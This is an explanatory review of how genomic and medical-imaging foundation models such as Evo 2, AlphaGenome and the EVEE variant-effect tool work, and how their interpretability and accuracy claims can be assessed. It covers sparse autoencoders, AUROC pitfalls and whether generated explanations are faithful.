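# Interpretability of scientific foundation models for genomics and medical imaging, and what it would take to trust them

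## The models, what they predict, and what it means to trust them

Scientific foundation models are large neural networks that learn from extensive biological or medical data, such as genomes, single-cell measurements and tissue images. They are called "foundation" models because developers train one network on broad, unlabelled data, and other researchers then adapt it to particular tasks, such as finding mutations that cause disease or detecting a tumour on a slide. Interpretability is the study of how such a network arrives at its output. It matters in this field because people cannot produce or check many of the outputs by eye. For example, a geneticist cannot read a million letters of DNA and tell what changing one of them will do.

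Researchers disagree about how a doctor or biologist should come to trust a model's output. Some want to study the network's internals, others would only test its predictions against outcomes, and a third group would rather build models whose workings people can follow. How well each approach can work depends partly on what the model learned to predict.

### How a DNA language model learns

DNA is a chain of four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A DNA language model treats the chain as text. It uses the letters so far to compute a probability for each of the four possible next letters. Training adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) slightly to raise the probability of the letter that actually follows. This requires no labels, because the next letter is already in the sequence. Text models learn to predict the next word in the same way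 (Consens, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*).

The largest open example is Evo 2, which Brixi, Durrant and colleagues described in a February 2025 preprint, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. *Nature* published the reviewed version in March 2026. The team came mainly from the Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip maker NVIDIA, and included staff of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. The full model has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA, taken from bacteria, archaea, plants, animals and the viruses that infect bacteria. Training began with stretches of at most 8,192 letters, mostly in and around genes, and later moved to stretches of up to one million. The model can therefore use up to one million letters at once, which is called its context,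 while a human chromosome can have hundreds of millions.

Two choices by Evo 2's developers affect how to interpret its results. They gave repetitive DNA a tenth of the normal weight in training, since long repeats would otherwise dominate. The only human genome in the training data is the standard reference sequence, so the model had no information about which human mutations are linked to disease.

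It can score mutations all the same. The likelihood of a sequence is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each of its letters in turn. A product of thousands of probabilities is a vanishingly small number, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The score of a mutation is then

log-likelihood of the changed sequence − log-likelihood of the normal sequence.

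In an example with invented numbers, a mutation changes the fifth letter of CCATGG from G to A. The first four letters are the same in both versions, so their terms cancel. At the fifth position, the model gives G a probability of 0.90 and A a probability of 0.02. The mutation also affects the prediction of the last letter, because the model predicts each letter from the ones before it. The final G has a probability of 0.60 after CCATG but only 0.30 after CCATA. The score is ln(0.02/0.90) + ln(0.30/0.60) = −3.8 − 0.7 = −4.5, which means the mutated sequence is 90 times less probable under the model. A mutation that replaced a letter of probability 0.40 with one of 0.35, with no effect on later letters, would score only −0.13. Evo 2 computes this sum over a window of 8,192 letters around the mutation.

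A strongly negative score counts as a sign of harm because natural selection tends to remove organisms in which a vital letter has changed. Vital letters therefore recur across species, and the network learns to give them high probabilities and their replacements low ones. Brixi and colleagues checked this on thousands of genes, although the training data did not mark where genes were. Scores fell sharply for mutations in the start codon, the three letters (usually ATG, as in the example) at which a cell begins to translate a gene into protein. They fell less for mutations in the third letter of later codons, which often leave the protein unchanged.

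Still, the score measures how unexpected a mutation is given evolutionary history, not how likely it is to cause disease. A mutation that causes harm late in life, after its carrier has had children, may leave little trace in the evolutionary record.

### Models of measurements, cells, methylation and images

AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, predicts the results of laboratory experiments from DNA sequence. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that takes in a million letters of DNA and puts out 5,930 human "tracks", each of which assigns values along the sequence for one kind of experiment in one kind of cell. The tracks cover how active each gene is, where the cell cuts and rejoins its RNA, how accessible the DNA is, and more. To assess a mutation, a user runs the model on the normal and the changed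 sequence and compares the predictions. The comparison can show, for example, that a gene is predicted to make more RNA in a particular type of cell, which is more specific than the single number Evo 2 gives. Because AlphaGenome was trained on experimental results and not on raw sequence, it fits the usual definition of a foundation model only loosely.

Its developers report that the model matched or beat the best outside software on 25 of 26 tests of mutation effects. They also report that it performs poorly on control elements more than 100,000 letters from the gene they act on and on differences between tissues, and that its predictions come without a measure of certainty. They had not yet tested it on the genomes of individual people, where such models are known to be weak. *Evolving computational paradigms for noncoding variant pathogenicity prediction* classes it as a predictor of molecular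 effects, whose output needs further evidence (the right tissue, the right stage of development, a plausible target gene) before anyone can infer disease from it.

Single-cell models work from RNA counts, which show how active each gene is in one cell. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) trained Geneformer on about 104 million human cells, as described in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*. Geneformer represents each cell as a list of genes, ranked by how active each is compared with its usual level. Training hides 15% of the genes, and the model learns to predict them from the rest, using a vocabulary of 20,271 genes. Ranking discards the absolute amounts. A rival model, scGPT, keeps a rough version of them. It sorts the amounts into bins and learns to predict the hidden values, according to *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome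 Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models*.

Researchers disagree about how much these cell models have learned. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* tested Geneformer and scGPT without further training and found that neither consistently beat simpler methods. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* covered more models and found much the same, except for a clear benefit when researchers had only one labelled cell of each type. Chen and colleagues report that their largest Geneformer, also without further training, beat fully trained alternatives on all four of their gene-level tasks. This favourable result comes from the model's own developers, but it need not conflict with the others, because it concerns properties of genes and the critical tests dealt mostly with sorting and arranging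 cells.

Methylation is a chemical tag on the DNA letter C that helps switch genes on or off without changing the sequence. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* presents models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained on human DNA with these tags included. One use is identifying the type of cell a DNA fragment came from. The developers also claim high accuracy in early detection of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. Their training data are proprietary, so an outside group could not rebuild the models from scratch.

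Medical imaging usually uses two networks, an encoder and a classifier. A microscope slide is too large for a network to process whole, so software cuts it into small tiles. The encoder, which is the foundation model, turns each tile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. It learns without labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches of an image or by giving similar embeddings to two distorted copies of the same tile. The classifier, a small network trained on labelled patient data, then combines the embeddings into a prediction, such as whether the tumour will respond to a drug. Radiology models treat X-rays and scans in a similar way. The classifier may be simple enough for a person to inspect, but this is of limited help because its input numbers have no stated meaning.

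### Measuring how often a model is right

Most of the accuracy figures in this field are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Suppose a model gives two sick patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients 0.6 and 0.2. The sick patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

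The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.75. A doctor therefore cannot learn from it whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% risk, or how many false alarms to expect when the disease is rare.

The figure also depends heavily on which non-cases the comparison includes. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a March 2026 progress report on the model, cites a test by Jiang and colleagues on the genomes of domesticated animals. Evo 2 separated the classes of mutation with an AUROC of 0.921 when they pooled all types of mutation, and 0.844 when they compared mutations only with others of the same type. This is probably because some types, such as those that cut a protein short, are harmful far more often than others, so a score can do well in the pool just by telling the types apart.

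A reported score can also be too high because of how the developers chose their final model. Brixi and colleagues trained a small classifier on Evo 2's embeddings of mutations in BRCA1, a gene in which some inherited mutations raise the risk of breast cancer. The labels came from laboratory measurements of which mutations disable the gene. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 on mutations held back from training. According to the preprint, however, they used results on those same mutations to decide which layer of Evo 2 to take the embeddings from and how much sequence to average over, so the 0.95 is probably somewhat higher than the classifier would score on new BRCA1 mutations.

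### Three things a user may want to trust

If a model flags a mutation in a patient's DNA as harmful, the patient mainly wants to know whether that is correct. Experiments and follow-up can settle this without anyone understanding the model. In April 2025 Consens and colleagues objected that nobody had built any of the genomes generated by Evo 2 and tested them in living cells. Arc Institute has since reported such a test, using a version of Evo 2 further trained on relatives of one small virus that infects bacteria. Of 285 designs, 16 multiplied and inhibited the growth of the intended bacteria. Those 16 work even if nobody can explain why, but a genome of 11 genes is very small and the result comes from the model's developers.

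A hospital considering buying the model also has to consider whether it is right for a reason that will hold elsewhere. The model may rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. It may also rely on recall of its training data. Consens and colleagues argue that most current evaluations do not distinguish comprehension from recall. They took no part in building Evo 2, though one of them, Anna Poetsch, helped build the smaller DNA model GROVER. When a model is trained on over 128,000 genomes, the training data will often include a close evolutionary relative of the test sequence. Consens and colleagues also note that a simple model using only the frequencies of short pieces of DNA performs well on many standard benchmarks. High scores on such benchmarks are weak evidence that a model will work on a sequence unlike any in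 its training data.

Biologists often also want the model's reason to be a true fact about biology. Avsec and colleagues used AlphaGenome to examine a mutation that switches on *TAL1*, a gene involved in a form of leukaemia. They changed the DNA letters around the mutation one at a time in the computer and found that the model's prediction depended on a new binding site for a protein called MYB. Laboratory work had already discovered that site, so this reason is sound. The same procedure picked out a second site nearby, which resembles the binding sites of a different family of proteins. Nobody knows what role, if any, this second site plays in the cell. The procedure shows that the site affects the model's output, so the explanation has some faithfulness as an account of the model. Its biological validity, meaning whether it is true of the organism, will remain unknown until someone does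 the experiment.

A model can deserve one of these three kinds of trust without deserving the others. A model that relied only on how well evolution has conserved each letter could be right about most harmful mutations, in every hospital, yet a biologist would learn nothing from it about how any of them acts. A model can also be right about mechanism but wrong about harm, as when a mutation creates the binding site that the model relies on but makes nobody ill. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one kind of trust as evidence for another. Testing on an independent cohort (patients recruited separately from those used to build the model) helps show whether predictions are right and stay right elsewhere, but it reveals little about mechanism. Attribution maps, which score each part of an input for its effect on a prediction, provide evidence about how a model reaches its predictions,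 as do probes and sparse autoencoders, two tools for reading embeddings. None of these tools can establish a fact about biology on its own.

### What "superhuman in its domain" means

A model is superhuman in its domain if it performs one defined task better than the best human experts, regardless of how it performs on other tasks. To show that a model is superhuman, evaluators have to give it and the experts the same cases, and compare both sets of answers with a reference answer that does not come from the experts.

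By that standard, none of the published tests of DNA and cell models described above shows superhuman performance. One of the main tests of Evo 2 uses ClinVar, a database in which experts have labelled mutations as disease-causing or benign. This test can't show that a model is better than the experts, because it would count a correct disagreement with them as an error. Evo 2 also wasn't the best program on every task. It came fourth, behind three more specialised programs, for single-letter changes in the protein-coding parts of genes, and first for non-coding DNA. The BRCA1 measurements come from a laboratory and would allow a fair comparison with human geneticists, but Brixi and colleagues compared Evo 2 with other programs instead. Avsec and colleagues did the same with AlphaGenome. It is uncertain whether single-cell models outperform even simple software. The Pleiades developers call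 their results on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease state of the art, but that claim compares the model with rival methods, not with neurologists.

Models are easier to compare with human experts in medical imaging than in genomics, because radiologists and pathologists read the same images and can be tested on the same tasks. Even so, a claim that a model outperforms experts needs evidence for each task. A model that grades one cancer better than pathologists may not do so for another, and pathologists do not normally attempt some tasks, such as inferring a tumour's mutations from its appearance.

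No one can estimate thousands of laboratory measurements by looking at raw DNA sequence, so there is no human performance to compare AlphaGenome with. Handling data that people cannot read is different from having superhuman skill. A mass spectrometer also does the former, and people do not usually call it superhuman. The difference affects how people can check a model. When experts can do a task fairly well, they can examine the model's stated reasons and reject some of them as absurd. That safeguard is much weaker for data that nobody can read, so the checking has to come mostly from experiments and from what later happens to patients.

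## The case for studying model internals in genomics

The case for studying a genomic model's internals starts from its training task, which is to predict the next letter of DNA. A model can do this better if it recognises what kind of DNA comes before that letter. Stretches that code for protein have a repeating three-letter pattern because the cell reads them in three-letter codons, and the DNA between genes lacks this pattern. Training should therefore favour networks that can tell the two apart. If so, a model that predicts DNA well has learned some biology, and researchers can look for it in the model's embeddings.

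Proponents argue that finding known biology inside a model gives some reassurance that its predictions are based on relevant biology, and that a pattern matching nothing known may be a discovery. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, published alongside the model in February 2025, describes DNA as a code that even experts struggle to read and expresses hope of learning biology from the model that people do not yet know. It also gives a practical reason to study the model's internals. Users can tell a text model in words what to write, but Evo 2 accepts only DNA, so adjusting its internals could be a way to direct what it generates. Goodfire describes its results on this as early. Brixi and colleagues present the same methods as a response to the criticism that large models are black boxes, and as a way to search genomes for biological systems nobody has described.

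Researchers who study protein models make a similar case. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, looked for internal patterns that help predict a property of a protein. When a pattern had no known function, they treated it as a hypothesis about an unknown mechanism.

Goodfire's staff analyzed Evo 2's embeddings for the preprint, so people with a commercial stake in the case for studying model internals produced much of the evidence below.

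### How a sparse autoencoder works

An embedding is hard to read because its individual numbers do not stand for individual properties. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 represents each letter of DNA by 4,096 numbers at every layer, but it probably has to represent many more properties than that. Networks seem to manage this through superposition, which means spreading each property over many numbers, so that each number helps represent many properties. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of software for interpreting mutations, describes the same thing in protein models, where a single unit can encode several concepts.

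A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It rewrites each embedding in terms of a large dictionary of features, allowing only a few to be active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one thing.

The SAE for Evo 2 starts with an encoder, which gives every feature in the dictionary a score. If x is the embedding of one letter, the scores are

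f = σ(Wₑx + bₑ).

Here Wₑ is a table of learned weights and bₑ is a list of learned offsets. The result f has 32,768 entries, eight times as many as the embedding.

The symbol σ stands for the rule that makes the result sparse, which in this SAE is BatchTopK. BatchTopK keeps the k × B highest scores across a batch of B letters and sets the rest to zero. With k = 64 and B = 16,384, it keeps about 1 million of 537 million scores, an average of 64 active features per letter. The number can be higher for letters in complicated stretches of DNA and lower in simple ones.

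A decoder then tries to rebuild the embedding from the features that survived:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, a list of 4,096 numbers. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its score and adds up the results.

Training adjusts all these weights to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between the original embedding and the rebuilt one. A second, smaller term in the loss applies to "dead" features, those that have not been active for 10 million inputs. It trains them to predict the part of the embedding that the reconstruction missed, which tends to bring them back into use.

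A small example with invented numbers shows how the steps work together. Each embedding has two numbers, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The batch has three letters and k is 1, so the rule keeps the three highest of the nine scores. The decoder's offsets are zero.

| Letter | Embedding | Scores for features 1, 2, 3 | After BatchTopK | Rebuilt embedding | Squared error |
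|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3.0, 2.0) | 2.9, 2.1, 0.4 | 2.9, 2.1, 0 | (2.9, 2.1) | 0.02 |
| Second | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.5, 0.6, 1.9 | 0, 0, 1.9 | (1.14, 1.52) | 0.01 |
| Third | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0.05 |

The first letter has two active features and the third has none. A rule that kept exactly one score per letter would have rebuilt the first embedding as (2.9, 0), with an error of 4.01. The example also represents three features with only two numbers, which works because few of the features are active together.

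Brixi and colleagues trained the main SAE on a billion embeddings, half from bacteria and archaea and half from the gene-rich parts of 16 eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants and animals). They trained a second SAE on eukaryotes alone. Both take embeddings from layer 26 of the 32 layers in a version of the 7-billion-parameter model saved before training finished. Goodfire tried several layers and chose this one because its features looked the most biologically interesting on first inspection. The BRCA1 classifier used embeddings from the 40-billion-parameter model, so the published features do not explain its predictions.

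The loss trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to reconstruct embeddings from a few features. Nothing in the loss depends on biology, so researchers have to test separately whether the features correspond to anything in a cell.

### How a feature gets its name

In a text model, a researcher can read the passages where a feature is most active and guess the theme, or ask another language model to guess. With DNA, the same procedure yields a list of strings such as GATTACCA, which mean nothing to a reader. Brixi and colleagues therefore started with a biological concept and searched for a feature that matched it, a method they call contrastive feature search.

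Finding candidate features requires a genome with annotations, which are labels marking where the genes and other elements lie. For each feature, the researchers take the average activity inside the regions with a given label and subtract the average activity outside them. The features with the largest differences are the candidates. Subtracting matters because some features are active on all the DNA of a given species. In an invented example, a feature that averages 0.9 both inside and outside genes has a difference of zero, while one that averages 0.5 inside and 0.02 outside has a difference of 0.48 and becomes a candidate "gene" feature.

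For the parts of human genes they used a stricter version, ranking features by the sum

Σ fᵢ(4mᵢ − 3),

where fᵢ is the feature's activity at letter i, and mᵢ is 1 if that letter carries the label and 0 if it does not. A unit of activity in the right place adds 1 to the total and a unit in the wrong place subtracts 3, so a feature that is active everywhere scores badly.

With 32,768 features to choose from, some will match almost any label fairly well by luck. A candidate needs a score on sequences that played no part in the search, and the usual one is F1. It combines precision, the share of the feature's active letters that carry the label, with recall, the share of labelled letters on which the feature is active:

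F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a feature is active on 100 letters, 80 of which lie in exons, and the sequence has 160 exon letters. The feature's precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 is 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match.

A feature's F1 score depends on what counts as a match, and Brixi and colleagues sometimes decided this after seeing how the feature behaved. For a feature that marks the start of exons, they counted the first 25 letters of each exon as correct because the feature tends to be active there. For a feature that responds to damaging mutations, they counted any activity within 100 letters after the mutation as a hit. Both choices are reasonable, since a feature can respond to a DNA element without becoming active at one exact letter, but both raise the score. In the second case, they chose the feature using a small set of sequences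 and estimated its F1 on 500 others, which guards against a lucky match.

### What researchers found in Evo 2

Most of the features Brixi and colleagues report correspond to textbook parts of a genome. In eukaryotes, a gene consists of exons, which the cell keeps in the final RNA, and introns, which it cuts out. Proteins fold into common local shapes, including coils (alpha-helices) and flat strands (beta-sheets).

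| Feature number | Where it is active | How the researchers picked it |
|---|---|---|
| 15680 | Protein-coding DNA, in humans and in bacteria | Weighted sum on human chromosome 1 |
| 28339 | Introns | Weighted sum on human chromosome 1 |
| 1050 | The first letters of an exon that follows an intron | Weighted sum on human chromosome 1 |
| 25666 | The last letter of an exon before an intron | Weighted sum on human chromosome 1 |
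| 28741 | DNA that codes for alpha-helices | Correlation with predicted protein shapes in *E. coli* |
| 22326 | DNA that codes for beta-sheets | Correlation with predicted protein shapes in *E. coli* |
| 19746 | Viral DNA inside bacterial genomes | Difference in average activity across 100 genomes |
| 24278 (eukaryote-only SAE) | DNA just after a mutation that shifts the reading frame or ends the protein early | Change in activity between normal and mutated human genes |

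The helix and sheet features are the most surprising, because Evo 2 was trained only on DNA, not on protein structures. However, the reference structures were themselves predictions from the program AlphaFold. Other features are active on short patterns near the start of human genes that resemble known binding sites for transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off.

The Evo 2 researchers studied feature 19746 of their model most closely. This feature is active on the known prophages of *E. coli*, which are stretches of viral DNA inserted into the bacterium's genome. It is also active in CRISPR arrays, where bacteria keep short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. To test whether the model had simply memorised viral sequences, the researchers scrambled the letters of every spacer. The feature's activity did not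 change, so they concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses rather than recalling particular viral sequences.

The experiment is evidence against memorisation, but it also makes the name "prophage feature" less exact, because the scrambled letters do not come from any virus. Anyone using the feature to find viral DNA would need to know that, in the array, it seems to respond to where the spacers sit, whatever they contain.

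The same feature also led to the preprint's closest result to a new biological finding. In the three places where the feature was most active outside annotated prophages, Brixi and colleagues found genes typical of prophages, including genes for enzymes that insert viral DNA into a chromosome. The annotation software may have missed real prophages there. Confirming this would take further work on the bacteria themselves, and three hand-picked places do not show how often the feature is right when its activity and the software's annotations differ.

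The researchers tested whether the exon and intron features carry over to another species by applying them to the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data. The features lined up with the exons of one gene, *PDK3*. However, the training data did include the African elephant, a close relative, and the researchers took the mammoth's exon positions from the elephant's genes. The result shows that the features work on a slightly altered elephant gene, but it is little evidence of how they would perform on an animal with no close relative in the training data.

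Goodfire has released the SAE's weights as *Sparse Autoencoders for Evo 2*, and others have begun to use them. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) used the SAE to look for features more active on the relevant regions of DNA of biosecurity interest. It reports that the features it found "may" encode a relevant signal. Its ordinary probe for antibiotic-resistance genes, trained on the same layer, reached an AUROC of 0.888. Reusing the SAE in this way is weaker evidence than independently repeating the original findings would be.

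Guan, He and Zhang, who work at institutes in China and Singapore, come closer to an outside check in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025). They trained an SAE on HyenaDNA, a small model that had learned only from the human genome, and found features for single letters and for the binding sites of several transcription factors. Precision was high but recall varied, so a feature was usually right when active but could miss many of the sites. The binding-site features are more interesting than the single-letter ones, since the letters are already part of the model's input. The binding-site features also suggest that the method does not depend on Evo 2's size or on Goodfire's involvement.

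### A benchmark with 55 concepts, and the protein models

Hand-picked features can make a model seem more interpretable than it is. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested Evo 2 more systematically, using 55 evaluations based on annotations of the human genome. SAE features were more interpretable than the raw embeddings in 42 of the 55, and 26 of those had an F1 above 0.7. In the same study, training the SAE on a mix of species and longer stretches of DNA helped it recover human genomic features.

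These results support the central claim for SAEs, that rewriting an embedding makes it easier to read. However, the SAE brought no improvement in 13 of the 55 evaluations, and in another 16 its features beat the raw embeddings but did not exceed an F1 of 0.7. Even an F1 of 0.7 is modest, since a feature with precision and recall both at 0.7 would miss three in ten of the labelled letters, and three in ten of the letters it activated on would fall outside the label. Features from the intermediate layers were the most interpretable in the study. Goodfire chose layer 26 by inspection and describes it as relatively late, so the published features may not be the most interpretable ones in Evo 2.

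Researchers applied the method to protein models before DNA models. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) of Stanford University trained SAEs on ESM-2, which learns from protein sequences much as Evo 2 learns from DNA. They found up to 2,548 interpretable features per layer, which correlated with up to 143 known concepts such as binding sites and functional domains (parts of a protein with their own function). *Nature Methods* published the work in 2025. According to an outside review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, the researchers used a small version of ESM-2 with 8 million parameters and had the language model Claude write descriptions of features. Claude could do this because databases already hold extensive notes on what each part of a protein does.

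In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also report finding biologically interpretable features in protein models. Evidence from a separate team is useful because the other groups overlap. Elana Simon of InterPLM and Etowah Adams, lead author of the other protein study, both co-wrote *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the reviewed version of the Evo 2 paper.

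*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* shows how an SAE can generate a hypothesis about what lets some nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, withstand heat. Features linked to heat resistance picked out chemical bonds already known to stabilise the molecule, as well as positions that nobody had studied. The study proposes these positions as further stabilising sites, which a laboratory could test by changing them and measuring the melting temperature. It also notes that interpreting the features still relies heavily on experts reviewing them by hand.

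Matching features to known concepts is the easier part of this work. If biologists have already labelled a concept, they can usually train a probe for it directly, without an SAE. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) cites a paper titled "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts." The same review lists Decode-gLM, a set of tools for interpreting, auditing and steering DNA models. A feature for an unknown concept, however, has no annotation to match, so F1 cannot confirm it. Some toolmakers are cautious for this reason. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for adapting DNA models, includes an SAE but describes it as an initial step, not yet a fully validated discovery tool.

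### EVEE, a tool that explains its predictions

The most ambitious product of this approach so far is EVEE (Evo Variant Effect Explorer), which Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, released in April 2026. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes how EVEE gives a score and a written explanation for each of 4.2 million mutations in ClinVar, the database of expert labels. About 2 million of these are "variants of uncertain significance", meaning experts cannot yet say whether they cause disease. A patient with such a result may wait years for a diagnosis.

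The score comes from a probe, a small classifier that takes Evo 2's embeddings as input without changing the model. The software runs the normal and mutated sequences through the 7-billion-parameter model and subtracts one set of embeddings from the other. This gives a list of numbers for each position along the DNA, which the probe reduces to one score.

Averaging over positions would lose information. In an invented example with two positions and two properties, one mutation disturbs both properties at the first position and neither at the second, giving the differences (1, 1) and (0, 0). Another disturbs a different property at each position, giving (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both average to (0.5, 0.5). EVEE instead uses covariance, the average of the product of two properties minus the product of their averages. The covariance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the first mutation and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for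 the second. The probe can therefore detect whether two disturbances occur together, for instance whether a mutation damages a particular pattern within a particular structure.

Some evidence suggests that this design helps. In *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, an undated note on Goodfire's site, ching-goodfire describes MAPS, a protein counterpart of EVEE. In an early test with a protein model, using covariance instead of simple averaging raised the AUROC from 0.882 to 0.933, and ching-goodfire reports a gap for Evo 2 as well. Goodfire no longer has the data from that test, so nobody can recompute the figures.

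The explanation comes from a separate set of probes. Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic trained each of these "annotation probes" on the embeddings of normal DNA to predict one known biological label, such as whether a position is a splice site (where the cell cuts and rejoins RNA) or part of a given protein domain. EVEE runs the probes on the normal and mutated versions and records the changes. For example, if the splice-site probe's output fell from 0.97 for the normal sequence to 0.08 for the mutated one (invented values), the record would show a large loss at a splice site. The complete record is the mutation's disruption profile. *EVEE* (2026), the public dataset behind the tool, holds about 4,900 probe outputs for each mutation.

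A language model then writes a paragraph on how the mutation might cause harm, using the strongest disruptions in the profile, the pathogenicity score, and background information about the gene and the mutation. In an example on Goodfire's site, the language model was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### What an AUROC of 0.997 measures

Goodfire reports that the pathogenicity probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter mutations in ClinVar. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues give the same number of mutations in *Interpretable variant effect prediction*, while another version of the *EVEE* abstract gives 833,000. The probe also reached 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although it had trained only on single-letter changes. Pearce and colleagues include staff of Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic, and the work was still under peer review when Goodfire announced it.

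A figure so close to 1 is less impressive than it looks because it combines easy and hard types of mutation, as Evo 2's higher score on domesticated animals did. The easy cases include silent mutations, which leave the protein unchanged and are usually harmless. The hard cases are mostly missense mutations, which swap one amino acid (a building block of the protein) for another.

Suppose a test set has 100 harmful mutations, of which 80 cut the protein short and 20 are missense, and 100 harmless ones, of which 80 are silent and 20 missense. A program that uses only the mutation type ranks protein-shortening mutations highest, missense next and silent ones last. It correctly orders 9,600 of the 10,000 pairs of a harmful and a harmless mutation. The other 400 pairs are ties between two missense mutations, and each tie counts as half. The program's AUROC is therefore 0.98, even though it cannot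 tell harmful missense mutations from harmless ones.

The real mix in ClinVar differs from this example, but missense mutations are probably a minority there too. ching-goodfire counted about 204,000 missense mutations in ClinVar with a usable label, roughly a quarter of 839,000 if the two counts used similar filters. Insertions and deletions vary in the same way. In a coding region, an insertion or deletion whose length is not a multiple of three shifts the reading frame and usually ruins the protein, so part of the 0.991 may also come from easy distinctions.

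Results for each mutation type would show how much this matters. Goodfire states that the probe outperforms other software across mutation types, but its announcement gives no separate figures for them. The closest figures come from an early test in the MAPS note, which covered 9,841 missense mutations in 60 genes and always tested probes on genes they had not trained on. Two existing programs, AlphaMissense with an AUROC of 0.963 and REVEL with 0.949, beat every newly trained probe, including one on layer 26 of Evo 2. The note concludes that it is fairer to call the probes "competitive" with such programs than "better". EVEE's own probe trained on far more data and may do better. Even so, for the mutations that doctors find hardest, an AUROC around 0.95 is a more realistic expectation than 0.997.

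A probe can also score well by recognising the gene, without learning anything about the mutation, because the share of harmful mutations varies greatly between genes. *MAPS*, another note by ching-goodfire, states that both MAPS and EVEE account for this by separating related genes in their evaluations. The MAPS results show why this is necessary. When the developers roughly quadrupled the pool of training data, performance rose on protein families that the probe had already seen but stayed flat on new ones. Averages also hid large differences between proteins. Of 161 proteins with enough test cases, half had an AUROC above 0.966, but 19 were below 0.8. At the ordinary cut-off, MAPS missed 15% of harmful mutations and flagged 9% of harmless ones.

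The test also leaves out the 2 million uncertain mutations, for which people most need EVEE, because computing an AUROC requires mutations that experts have already labelled harmful or harmless. The uncertain ones are probably harder to classify, since experts with access to the published evidence could not decide. In addition, some ClinVar labels rest partly on earlier prediction software.

Laboratory assays avoid most of these problems because they measure what a mutation does to a protein or cell, regardless of what experts believe about it. *EVEE* reports that performance "transfers" to assays of four genes: BRCA1, BRCA2, TP53 (commonly mutated in many cancers) and LDLR (in which mutations can cause high cholesterol). Neither the abstract nor Goodfire's announcement gives the scores. Outsiders can check some of this because the public dataset includes EVEE's score for every mutation next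 to those of AlphaMissense, REVEL and other programs. They could compute the AUROC for missense mutations alone in an afternoon, but a fair test would also require knowing which mutations the probe was trained on.

### Whether EVEE's explanations are faithful

Goodfire tested the written explanations on 154 mutations whose ClinVar labels had strong support. A language model graded each explanation on whether it covered the mechanism, was biologically accurate and was specific. The explanations averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the disruption profile, from only basic information about the mutation. The profile therefore adds something that the language model could not supply from its general knowledge of the gene. However, the announcement reports no grading by geneticists.

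This tested whether the explanations were biologically valid, not whether they were faithful to how the model reached its score. In EVEE an explanation can easily be valid without being faithful, because the pathogenicity probe and the annotation probes are separate classifiers that read the same embeddings. Suppose a mutation destroys a splice site. An annotation probe detects this, and the language model writes that the mutation is harmful because it disrupts splicing. But the pathogenicity probe may have given its high score for a different reason, such as how well evolution has conserved that DNA letter. The explanation would then describe the mutation's effect correctly but give the wrong reason for the score, and it would mislead a doctor who used it to judge how far to trust that score.

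The MAPS work is a reason to take this possibility seriously. In a test on an earlier protein model, ching-goodfire predicted harm from the changes in 18 named annotations alone and reached an AUROC of only 0.669. A simple likelihood score of the kind described for Evo 2, which needs no labels, reached 0.873 on the same mutations, and adding the annotations raised it only to 0.879. A probe on the full difference between embeddings reached 0.909, though with a newer model. The named annotations therefore missed most of what separates harmful from harmless mutations, and the note describes the profile as "a lossy explainer, not a predictor". EVEE has thousands of annotations, so its profiles probably lose less, but how much less is unknown.

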